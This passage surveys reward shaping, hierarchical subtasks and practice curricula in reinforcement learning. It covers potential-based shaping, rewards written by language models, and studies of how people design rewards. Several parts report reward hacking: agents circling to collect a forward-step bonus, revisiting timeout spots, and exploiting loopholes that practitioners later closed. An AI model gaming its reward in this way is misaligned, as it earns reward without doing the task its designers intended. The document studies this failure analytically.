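The first two rows show the same task on grids of different sizes. On the small grid, the learner finds the key, the door and the goal by chance often enough to learn without help. On the larger one it almost never does, so it fails without the hand-written reward and succeeds completely with it. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the learner for visiting unfamiliar states on the larger grid, but none of the three bonus sizes they tested raised success above 1%, because the learner needed a signal that the key and the door mattered.

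In the four-room task, the learner did worse with every kind of added reward that Wang and colleagues tried than with no added reward. The task has no intermediate stage, such as fetching a key, that an expert could reward. A reward for getting closer to the goal could draw the learner towards a wall instead of a doorway, although this may not be the reason for the poor results. In the six-room task, the learner given the hand-written reward never succeeded in the episodes measured.

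### Learning from the wrong goal

Experts can also keep the sparse reward and change how the learner uses its failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) argues for this partly because good hand-written rewards take a lot of work. It gives the example of a robot trained to stack one brick on another, whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms in its reward.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* trains a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. After each episode, the learner replays what happened as if it had been aiming for something it actually achieved. For example, if a hockey player misses the net to the right, the shot would have scored in a net placed further to the right, so the learner can treat the miss as a successful example of hitting that other target. The paper reports that this makes learning possible even when the only reward signals success or failure.

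On the lock, an attempt that gets three steps right and then fails counts as a success at the goal "reach step 3", so the learner can use it to learn the first three actions for that goal. This helps with opening the lock only if the learner applies what it knows about one goal to similar ones, as a neural network may. A learner with a separate table for each goal would learn nothing about reaching step 20 from its success at step 3.

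The expert no longer has to say which states are promising, but must define a set of possible goals and a test for whether each has been reached. Where that is easy, experiments should compare a learner given a hand-written reward with one that reuses its failures in this way, because beating a learner that ignores its failures is much weaker evidence for the reward.

### Teaching a humanoid to run

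Robot designers usually add a reward at every moment the robot is in a desirable position, such as standing upright, instead of using the potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared this direct method with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. The learner controlled ten leg joints and had to run and turn at commanded speeds.

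The basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and not falling. Jeon and colleagues then added terms for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and well-aligned leg joints. The robot earned these terms at every step in the direct version, and earned the change in each term from one step to the next in the potential-based version. Jeon and colleagues ran these two versions and a third with only the basic reward ten times each, and compared all three on the basic reward.

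All three rewards led to similar performance. With the potential-based version, the robot learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 for the basic reward. With the basic reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inwards and often fell on fast turns, and both kinds of added reward corrected this.

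The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked about equally well across the range. With large direct rewards, the robot maintained its posture at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target height, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639 metres.

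Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact form covered by the theorem. Learning was unstable when they included the discount factor in the added reward, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the training. This technically gives up policy invariance. Some algebra shows how much:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in square brackets is the safe form. The remainder is a direct reward equal to 1% of the new state's score. For staying upright, this remainder is at most 0.01 per step, compared with 5 in the direct version. At ten times its normal weight it is at most 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 that the direct version gives at a tenth of its normal weight. This would explain why the robot was so insensitive to the weights even though the theorem no longer applied.

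The safe form can penalize good behavior, which may explain the instability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds a perfect posture with a score of 1 loses 0.01 at every step, because the added reward is the discounted score of the new posture minus the full score of the old one. A robot that improves its posture by less than about 1% in one step also earns a negative added reward. These losses do not change the best policy, but they can mislead a learner early in training.

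### Why correct scores can still fail

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learner's starting estimates can decide whether such losses matter. Suppose a Q-learner starts with the same estimate $Q_0$ for every action. After trying an action for the first time, it raises its estimate only if the total reward, including the added part, is greater than

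$$(1-\gamma)\,Q_0.$$

For shaping to help straight away, right actions should earn more than this threshold and wrong ones less.

On the lock, even perfect scores can fail this test. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the true values as scores, a right action earns 0 and a wrong action at the start earns −0.019. If all estimates start at −1, the threshold is −0.05. The wrong action's reward is above that, so its estimate rises and the learner tends to repeat the mistake. If the estimates start at 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even a right action's estimate falls. Only starting estimates between about −0.38 and 0 ensure that one try raises the estimate of every right action and lowers the estimate of every wrong one.

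Müller and Kudenko found the same effect on a 25-by-25 grid, again with the true values as scores. Learners whose value estimates started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. A learner that started at 0 improved quickly but took longer to become reliable, because untried actions looked as good as the right ones. Starting very slightly below 0 solved this.

It is hard to set the starting estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the scores instead. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the score of every state except the end states raises the reward for each move between them by $b$. To cancel the mismatch, the expert should choose

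$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward per step. They tested this on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, training five learners for each combination. When only the goal gave a reward, a learner found the best route within 250,000 steps only if its offset matched its starting estimate. All the learners had the same ranking of states, based on the exact distance to the goal.

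The correction had a side effect when every step gave a reward of -1. If the estimates start at zero and the discount factor is 0.95, the formula lowers every score by 20. End states must keep a score of zero, so a learner gains about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it only ran out of time. Some learners found the goal quickly, but others kept returning to where their time had previously run out and did not learn the task within the training period.

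The offset also mattered for learners with neural networks, in tests with ten runs per setting. In one test, the learner balanced a pole on a cart and earned 1 for every step it lasted. Scoring states by the pole's uprightness helped when the offset was zero or negative, but performance was close to zero with any positive offset. In the other test, a car had to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the learner lost 1 per step. Each state's score was the car's speed. The learner solved the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1. An offset of 1 worked best, which is the value the formula predicts when starting estimates are near zero.

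The size of the scores also matters because the learner loses its accumulated score when it reaches the goal. Suppose the lock's score rises by 0.1 per right step, with no discounting. The last right action earns the reward of 1 but loses a score of 1.9, for a total of −0.9, so opening the lock looks like a mistake the first time. If the score rises by 0.05 per step, the same action earns a total of 0.05, which encourages the learner to open the lock again, even though the best policy is the same in both versions. An expert who ranks every state correctly therefore still needs to know the size of the final reward and something about the learner's starting estimates.

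### Learning how far to trust the expert

Instead of expecting the expert to get these numbers right, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a program adjust them. If $f$ is the expert's added reward, the learner trains on

$$r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where $z$ is a weight that can differ for each state and action. The learner improves its policy using this combined reward. The program then changes the weights in whatever direction makes the resulting policy earn more of the original reward, $r$. A weight near zero ignores the expert, and a negative weight does the opposite of what the expert advises.

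Hu and colleagues first tested this on balancing a pole, with 20 runs per method. The original reward was −1 when the pole fell and zero otherwise. A helpful added reward gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction that reduced the pole's tilt. When the learner could choose only between fixed pushes, PPO alone kept the pole up for about 170 of a possible 200 steps, and PPO with the added reward reached almost 200. When the learner could vary the force freely, the added reward made little difference. In that version, two of the three variants of their method raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8.

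They then reversed the advice, so that the learner lost 0.1 whenever it reduced the tilt. Learners that simply added this reward performed badly throughout, as did those using Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning any advice into a potential function, a method in which Behboudian and colleagues had identified a flaw. With learned weights and freely variable force, the best two variants recovered to about 180 steps and the third to 130, because their weights had become negative and turned the bad advice into good advice. Even when the added rewards were random values between −1 and 1, the best results were about 170 steps with variable force and 150 with fixed pushes.

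Hu and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which replaced the separate weights with one weight for the whole task. It learned faster than all the other versions when the advice was consistently good or consistently bad. It did worse when the advice was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left, since no single weight suits both cases. Separate weights are therefore most useful when an expert understands one part of the task and misunderstands another.

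In a second set of tests, Hu and colleagues trained five simulated robots with an added reward for using little force, which conflicted with moving well. They ran each method ten times. On a one-legged hopper, two of their variants did far better than the other methods. Both first reduced the force they used, as the added reward encouraged, and then increased it.

The method can correct bad advice only if the original reward gives the learner enough information to detect it. A pole-balancing learner gets that information every time the pole falls. On the lock, a learner with a backwards score stays near the start and earns an original reward of zero whatever its weights are, so it cannot detect the bad advice until it opens the lock by chance. Learned weights therefore offer the least protection on tasks like the lock, where experts' rewards are most needed.

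### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also replaced the expert with a language model that writes the reward as program code. Wang and colleagues, who focus on why such rewards fail, describe two earlier systems. Eureka generates hundreds of candidate rewards for controlling simulated robots, tests them by training learners with them, and uses the results to evolve better ones. Text2Reward writes a reward from a description of the task and a compact summary of the environment.

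In their main experiments, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of each task and a list of the information the reward could use, including the learner's position, what it was carrying, and short descriptions of events. They asked the model for one reward function, used it to train the learner with PPO, and repeated the process ten times.

With model-written rewards, the average success rate on the 8-by-8 key-and-door task was 58.3%, compared with 2.3% without an added reward and 100% with the hand-written one. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, and almost all of the variation came from differences between the rewards the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues trained repeatedly with the same reward, results varied by only 0.3 points. On easier tasks, a model-written reward could do harm, lowering success from 99.8% to 85.3% on the 5-by-5 version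 and from 64.4% to 38.2% on the lava task.

One of the worst rewards added 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles collecting it, much like the bicycle in 1998, and completed the task only about 5% of the time. In other cases the model mixed up the numbers for different actions or tried to use information that did not exist. These errors disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the model complete documentation.

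The model then revised its rewards. After a trial of 500 episodes, a program checked the learner's average reward and success rate. If the reward was high but success was low, the program warned the model that the learner might be collecting rewards without completing the task. After up to three revisions, success rose to 97.6% on the 8-by-8 task. On the corridor task, it reached 86.7%, compared with 31.2% for the model's first attempts and 29.2% for the hand-written reward, which had no such trials. The corridor results were unstable, and the same procedure averaged only 55.2% in a later set of five runs.

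Much of the improvement came from advice that people had written. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward and asked it to try again, it reached 68.6% on the 8-by-8 task and 11.5% on the corridor task. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular trial, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The diagnosis may have helped further, but ten runs were too few to show it.

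Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the model had the full documentation and the list of mistakes from the start. They tested Haiku and two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on both tasks. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the six showed a reliable benefit from revision. Using the same number of model calls to generate a group of candidate rewards was also competitive with revision.

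The language model chose the bonuses, but people still supplied the task description, the information available to the reward, the list of mistakes and the test for success. The success test was hard to replace. In two of the simulated robot tasks, which rewarded running or hopping and had no clear point of success, the original checks gave false warnings and led the model to make worse revisions. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a check on whether the return was still rising. This removed one source of false warnings but did not reliably improve how well the robots moved.

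## Simulation experiments with hand-made subtasks and graded tasks

Splitting a task into subtasks limits what the learner can try, adds rewards for reaching subgoals, and changes which states the learner visits and how much it has to remember about them. Experiments with hand-made subtasks often show large gains, but many of them compare a learner with all of these changes to an ordinary learner, so it is hard to say which changes helped.

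### A taxi passenger who changes destination

Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of the taxi task. Each move had a 20% chance of sending the taxi to one side. Once the taxi had driven one square with the passenger on board, the passenger chose a new destination with probability 0.3. Dietterich added this change of destination so that the hierarchy could not represent the best policy. Under the hierarchy, a taxi that has started driving to the old destination must finish that subtask before setting off for the new one.

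The hierarchy helped from the start because it ruled out obvious mistakes, such as trying to put down a passenger who was not in the taxi. But MAXQ took longer than ordinary Q-learning to reach a good policy when every subtask used every variable. When each subtask used only the variables relevant to it, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 actions. Q-learning needed about twice as many actions to reach the same level, but it kept improving and overtook MAXQ.

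MAXQ can get past this ceiling if the learner stops committing to subtasks once it has learned their values. Dietterich at first let the learner take up to 500 actions before reconsidering its subtask, then lowered this limit by 10 after each trial, so that after 50 trials it reconsidered at every step. Performance dipped during the change and then rose to the best possible level. The expert's subtasks therefore sped up early learning on this task without limiting the final policy.

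In a 10-by-10 maze with 12 landmarks as subgoals, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as Q-learning, but its final routes were about one step longer, even when the learner reconsidered its choice of subgoal at every step.

Parr's maze of hallways and obstacles has no irrelevant variables for the learner to ignore. MAXQ had to store 52,043 estimates, compared with fewer than 16,704 for Q-learning, yet it learned about ten times as fast. The subtasks in this maze contained much more of the expert's knowledge, including how to follow a wall around an obstacle. The comparison is not quite even, though, because Dietterich gave the two learners different exploration rules and chose MAXQ's starting estimates carefully.

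### The first door in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down ladders and fetch a key, which earns 100 points, then open a door for another 300. A learner that explores at random almost never reaches the key. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, scored 0, and the best earlier system averaged 4.16.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for on-screen objects such as the key, the doors and the ladders. A high-level policy chose one of these objects as a subgoal, and a low-level policy earned a reward for reaching it. Nobody told the learner which objects mattered or in what order. It first learned to reach the easy ones, such as the middle ladder, and later chose the key more and more often. By the end it scored about 400 points per episode, the full reward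 for the key and the door.

The learner spent about 2.3 million steps practising on randomly chosen objects, then another 2 million training both policies together. The published score curve covers only the second phase, which is less than half of the training. Kulkarni and colleagues also did not test an ordinary learner that earned a bonus for reaching each object, so the result does not show how much the two-level structure added. They say the learner would need a way to find objects automatically, a short-term memory and the ability to abandon a subgoal partway to play the whole game.

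They also ran a small test in which the subgoals contained no expert knowledge. The learner starts at the second of six states in a row, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Moving left always works, and moving right works half the time. The learner earns 1 at the end if it has visited the sixth state, and 0.01 otherwise. Q-learning ended up earning 0.01, while a two-level learner that could choose any state as a subgoal averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even a learner that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state before the first only one time in five. Practising how to reach states can therefore help even when nobody has said which states are important.

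### StarCraft II in stages

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) chose the game's two short practice games in which trained programs lagged furthest behind human experts.

In one game, the player has to train soldiers called marines, which requires minerals, a supply depot and a barracks. Xu and colleagues wrote a separate practice game for building depots, one for building barracks, and one for training marines with both buildings already in place. The learner played these in order, then the full game. The researchers split the other game, which rewards collecting minerals and gas, in a similar way.

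The table compares the average scores that Xu and colleagues report for the resulting learners, two earlier systems and a human expert.

| | Expert subtasks | 2017 baseline | 2019 system | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build marines | 6.7 | 3 | 123 | 133 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 478.5 | 3,978 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Training samples per game | 3.4 million (marines), 10 million (minerals and gas) | 600 million | 10 billion | |

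In the marines game, the best of five learners with subtasks scored 6.7, twice the 2017 baseline's score, with less than 1% of the experience, but the worst scored barely 0.1. In the other game, the learner earned about an eighth of the baseline's score. Xu and colleagues suggest that this game depends more on performing each skill precisely than on finding the right sequence. The rewards also differed greatly in scale, with several thousand available for collecting resources and less than a hundred for building refineries.

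These results do not isolate the effect of the subtasks, because Xu and colleagues do not report a run of the same learner trained only on the full game with the same amount of experience.

The subtasks did make it easier to see what went wrong. The worst learner in the marines game built barracks only occasionally, by chance. The schedule moved a learner on when the experience allotted to a subtask ran out, even if it had not mastered that subtask, so this learner started the full game without a skill it needed. An expert who sets graded tasks also has to decide what happens when the learner fails one.

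### Planning on an expert's map

An expert who can't describe exactly how a robot moves may still be able to draw a rough map of its surroundings. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) used such maps to train a simulated robot that can drag objects with a magnet. Each task takes hundreds of steps, and the robot earns a reward only for completing it. A planner finds the shortest route on the map and gives the policy the next place on that route as a subgoal. The remaining distance also serves as a potential function for reward shaping.

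To separate the effect of the subgoals from that of the added reward, they trained another learner with the same potential function but no subgoals. It did as well as the learner with subgoals in a U-shaped maze, and nearly as well at fetching a key to open a door. It did much worse at crossing a room with lava in unpredictable places and at delivering one of several randomly placed objects. Subgoals seem to help more when a policy has to work in many different layouts.

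Jewett and Saisubramanian also varied the amount of detail in the map. One map divided the area into small squares, and the other showed only which room the robot was in and which objects it was near. Both maps worked for the key-and-door task. The room map failed in the U-shaped maze and on the lava task, because each has only one room and the robot could make a lot of progress without any change on the map.

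Even a detailed map can lead the planner to choose a subgoal that the robot cannot reach. If a locked door takes up a whole square, for example, the map does not show which side of the door the robot is on. The fix was to treat the space on each side of the door as part of the neighbouring square.

The detailed map also helped in situations the learner had not met in training. After practising in mazes with at most one wall of a certain type, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in mazes with two or three. It delivered objects in new colours about 60% of the time. It failed at the delivery task with the room map, but did much better once the subgoal included the object's position.

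Unlike a MAXQ hierarchy, this method does not rule out any policy, because the agent can learn to ignore the subgoal. The added reward is potential-based, and Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that the best policy stays the same even with a poor map.

### Correct options that slow learning

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even correct subtasks can make learning slower. They used a building with four rooms and 104 squares. The learner starts in one corner room and earns a reward only at the goal, near the opposite corner. An expert gives it four options, each of which follows the best route to one of the doorways. The learner can still use its ordinary moves. The results are averages over 50 runs.

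| When and where the learner has the options | Result compared with no options |
|---|---|
| Everywhere, from the start | Slower |
| Everywhere, after 20 episodes | The same at first, then a rapid improvement to the best policy |
| From the start, but not in the room with the goal | Faster |

Until the learner first finds the goal, it chooses at random. Every option takes it to a doorway, and every doorway is at least five steps from the goal. In the goal's room it has four moves and four options, so its chance of following any particular five-step route to the goal is 1 in 32,768 ($8^5$), compared with 1 in 1,024 ($4^5$) without the options (ignoring moves that go in an unintended direction). After 20 episodes the options do less harm, because the learner already knows roughly where the goal is and seldom leaves the room once it gets there.

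Jong and colleagues also questioned the evidence from earlier studies, which had often introduced options partway through training and learned their policies by experience replay (training again on stored moves). They repeated this procedure with a control. After 20 episodes, one learner used its stored moves to learn policies for the four doorway options, while another received no options and used the same number of updates to improve its ordinary value estimates. Both improved by the same amount, so the replay could account for the whole gain.

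They then tried starting every value estimate too high, to encourage exploration. The options then neither harmed nor helped learning, because the learner had to try every ordinary move often enough to find that it was no better before settling on an option. Even a learner with a ready-made option leading straight to the goal learned no faster than one without options.

The options helped a lot when they replaced the ordinary moves. One learner was limited to options outside the goal's room and to ordinary moves inside it. It learned very quickly because it never had to explore most of the other three rooms. This is consistent with Fruit and Lazaric's proof, in which an optimistic learner gains from options when it chooses among them instead of among actions. But the expert has to know which room contains the goal. If the goal were in the middle of another room, this learner might never find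 it.

### Separating the benefits of hierarchy

By 2019, learners with two levels of policy were solving simulated robot tasks on which ordinary learners made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* In their four tasks, a four-legged robot had to get through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a block to a target, in one case through a maze. In the main design they studied, a high-level policy chose a new position as the robot's subgoal every ten steps, and a low-level policy moved its legs. The designers supplied the coordinate system for these positions, but the learner chose the subgoals itself.

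Such a hierarchy might make learning easier, because the high-level policy makes fewer decisions and deals with positions instead of joint movements. Or it might help the robot explore, because aiming for a position moves it further than random leg movements do.

To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary learner alongside the hierarchical one. The ordinary learner took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical learner's experience and the rest from its own. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the ordinary learner should still have done much worse. It did about as well as the hierarchical learner on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor.

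To do this, the ordinary learner had to use the rewards from three steps instead of one in each update, so that value passed back to earlier steps faster. An ordinary learner with this change but no borrowed experience made almost no progress, so most of the benefit came from the experience that the hierarchy collected.

Nachum and colleagues then tried to collect equally useful experience without a hierarchy. In one method, the robot switched at random between a policy trained on the real reward and another trained to reach randomly chosen positions. In the other, it switched at random among five policies, all trained on the real reward. Each method matched the hierarchical learner on three of the four tasks. The method with random positions did worse at pushing a block through a maze, and the one with five policies did worse at clearing the obstacle. Both usually worked better when the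 robot stayed with one policy for several steps before switching.

The method with five policies uses no subgoals, so on three of these tasks a learner could do without them. Experts' subtasks can also help in ways other than exploration. MAXQ gained a lot in the taxi task from ignoring irrelevant variables, which the hierarchies in this study did not do. Nachum and colleagues used one type of robot and five runs per method, and they did not test whether subtasks help a learner adapt to new tasks. Jewett and Saisubramanian later found a clear advantage there.

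Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, found that in tasks with sparse rewards and no randomness, ready-made skills help less when the solutions are less compressible. For example, if a lock's 20-step combination is a five-step pattern repeated four times, a skill for that pattern shortens the solution to four steps, but a random combination has no such pattern.

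### A memory task taught in stages

A fair test of graded tasks has to count the time spent on the easy versions, as the 1985 cart experiments did.

*Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) studied this kind of teaching, in which a teacher breaks a task into components. *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011), a doctoral thesis supervised by Dayan, gives a full count for a memory task called 12-AX. A network sees a stream of letters and numbers and must respond to each one, pressing one key if it is a target and another if it is not. If the last number was 1, the target is an X that comes straight after an A. If the last number was 2, the target is a Y that comes straight after a B. The network must therefore remember the last number for a long time and the last letter for one step.

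In the first four stages, the network learned to remember the number over longer and longer gaps. It then learned to respond to whatever followed an A, and after that to whatever followed a B. The seventh stage was the full task. Krueger measured training in epochs of about 150 symbols and ran each test 100 times, leaving out the roughly 5% of runs that failed to learn.

A network trained only on the full task needed 186 epochs on average to learn it. A network that had already trained on the easy stages needed 39. The easy stages took the equivalent of another 74 epochs, so training in stages took 113 in total, about 40% less. The advantage was larger when the task had longer sequences.

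This saving depended on how the network stored what it learned. Krueger gave it a fresh block of memory for each new component and switched off the earlier blocks until the final stage, to stop new lessons from overwriting old ones. With the same lessons in the same order but all the memory active throughout, the final stage alone took 235 epochs, longer than learning the full task from scratch. Doubling the memory reduced this only to 210. In the successful version, the expert therefore had to decide when to allocate new memory as well as what to teach.

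The network in these tests learned from the correct response to every symbol, unlike a typical reinforcement learner, which learns from a sparse reward. The savings might be different for a learner that has to find its reward first. But forgetting can affect both kinds of learner. Xu and colleagues guarded against it in StarCraft by bringing back the mineral-collecting reward in the last stage.

### Choosing the order of practice

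The best order is hard to predict. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) note that training on components first can determine whether an animal learns a complex task quickly, slowly or not at all. They set out to develop a theory because trainers had none to guide them.

*An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) compared several orders on three sequence-learning tasks, using the same type of memory network as Krueger. The order had little effect on how well the trained network handled new examples. It did affect how fast the network learned, but the best order differed from task to task. The most successful hand-made order moved through the tasks by difficulty while mixing in examples from all of them. This may have worked partly because the network kept practising what it had already learned. An automatic method for choosing what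 to practise next was very competitive with all the hand-made orders.

*Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (2025) goes further and uses the learner's rate of improvement to decide when to switch to a harder task or return to an easier one. This rule came close to the best possible schedule on a sequence-learning task. It also reliably trained neural-network learners to navigate when rewards were sparse and delayed. The expert still has to supply the graded tasks but does not need to know in advance how long the learner should spend on each.

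The choice of practice tasks can matter as much as their order. An abstract published by Neuroscience News describes networks trained on a betting task previously given to rats. The networks learned it much better after practising simpler tasks that used the same underlying skills. Unlike networks with conventional pretraining, they also adopted strategies like the rats', such as working out hidden conditions that changed slowly.

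## Studies of the people who write the rewards and subtasks

In most of the simulation experiments, the researchers wrote the rewards or subtasks themselves. A few studies had other people write them. Many of these people understood the task but could not turn their knowledge into numbers that trained the learner to do it.

### How practitioners write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and large companies who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined it by trial and error, and 15 had used reward shaping. For a first draft, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had borrowed someone else's reward, and only 10 had started by specifying a performance objective. (They could give more than one answer.)

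Practitioners most commonly judged a reward by training an agent with it and watching the result. Seven had rewritten the reward to close a loophole they caught their agent exploiting, and thirteen had changed it because the agent had stopped improving. Practitioners who adjust a reward by trial and error are trying both to describe the task correctly and to make one particular algorithm learn it quickly, and a change that helps with one aim can hurt the other.

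### Thirty experts and a simple task

To study how people write rewards, Booth and colleagues used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, but it works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

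Thirty participants had an hour to train the best agent they could. All came from four US research universities and had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. Each participant thought aloud while choosing an algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not.

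A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the true objective as the best policy under the simple reward. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards met this standard. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so the other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

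The table shows two of the failed rewards next to the simple one.

| State | Simple reward | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reward A works when the food is close to the water and fails when it is far away. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating. An agent that does the task properly walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back, or turns round early if it becomes thirsty on the way. With the food three steps away, this earns about 0.62 per step on average, so it is worth doing. With the food nine steps away, the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives on 61% of trips, and the average falls to about 0.39. The best policy is then to stay at the water. (These figures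 ignore discounting and assume that constant drinking prevents thirst.)

Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0.1 would fix this. The agent would then earn about 0.23 per step by fetching distant food and 0.1 by staying at the water. The best and worst states are the same in both versions, so knowing which states are good and bad is not enough to write this reward. The participant who wrote Reward A had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect it at the water, but still submitted one.

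### Rating moments instead of adding them up

Booth and colleagues traced most of the failures to how people thought about reward. In the recordings, 83% of participants chose reward values by rating how good each state was. For example, the participant who wrote Reward B reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty.

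This is a sensible judgement about a single moment, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But the learner adds up the rewards from every step, and under Reward B it gets the most reward by drinking forever. The bonus for the first step of the lock had the same fault. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

Non-experts who gave feedback to a learner also ignored how their rewards would add up, according to a 2015 study by Knox and Stone that Booth and colleagues cite. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Mark Ho and colleagues argued that this happens because people use rewards mainly to signal which behaviour they want, much as they would use praise.

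A pupil who understands the signal has no reason to exploit it, but a program that maximises reward may repeat a loop to collect more, as the one controlling the simulated bicycle did.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can also be too closely fitted to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the setting where the designer tested it but does worse than the other across a wider range of settings.

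To see how common this might be, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of only 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means the two settings agreed on which of two random rewards was better about 53.5% of the time. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts an estimate, gave a tau of 0.11.

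Each ranking used ten runs per reward, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but the differences remained when Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

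How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that their participants had written and trained four algorithms on each. The rankings of the rewards were clearly related for only one of the six pairs of algorithms, with a tau of 0.25. In the most extreme case, an agent trained on the same reward was free of hunger for 46 steps per episode with one algorithm and almost none with another. When they repeated that comparison 30 times, the gap shrank to about 28 steps against 3.

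Participants also tended to abandon rewards that would have worked better with other algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in at least the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is fairly loose, because a difference of 4 steps out of 200 with a single algorithm was enough, but some differences were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one of the algorithms, in favour of one that gave 0.2.

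An experiment that compares two algorithms is weaker if someone tuned the reward for one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed measure of success and once as a setting that the designer can adjust for each algorithm.

### Checking a reward against whole attempts

If people go wrong by judging single moments, it may help to show them how their reward adds up over a whole attempt. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of attempts and says which is better. A program then checks whether the reward gives the preferred attempt a higher return. If it agrees with the person on $P$ pairs and disagrees on $Q$, and there are no ties, the score is

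$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

This is Kendall's tau again, with the person's ranking in place of one of the algorithms'.

Their example is a car that gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks that driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The reward ranks the other five of the six possible pairs as a person would, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In tasks without an end, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states, because it then shifts both expected returns by the same amount.

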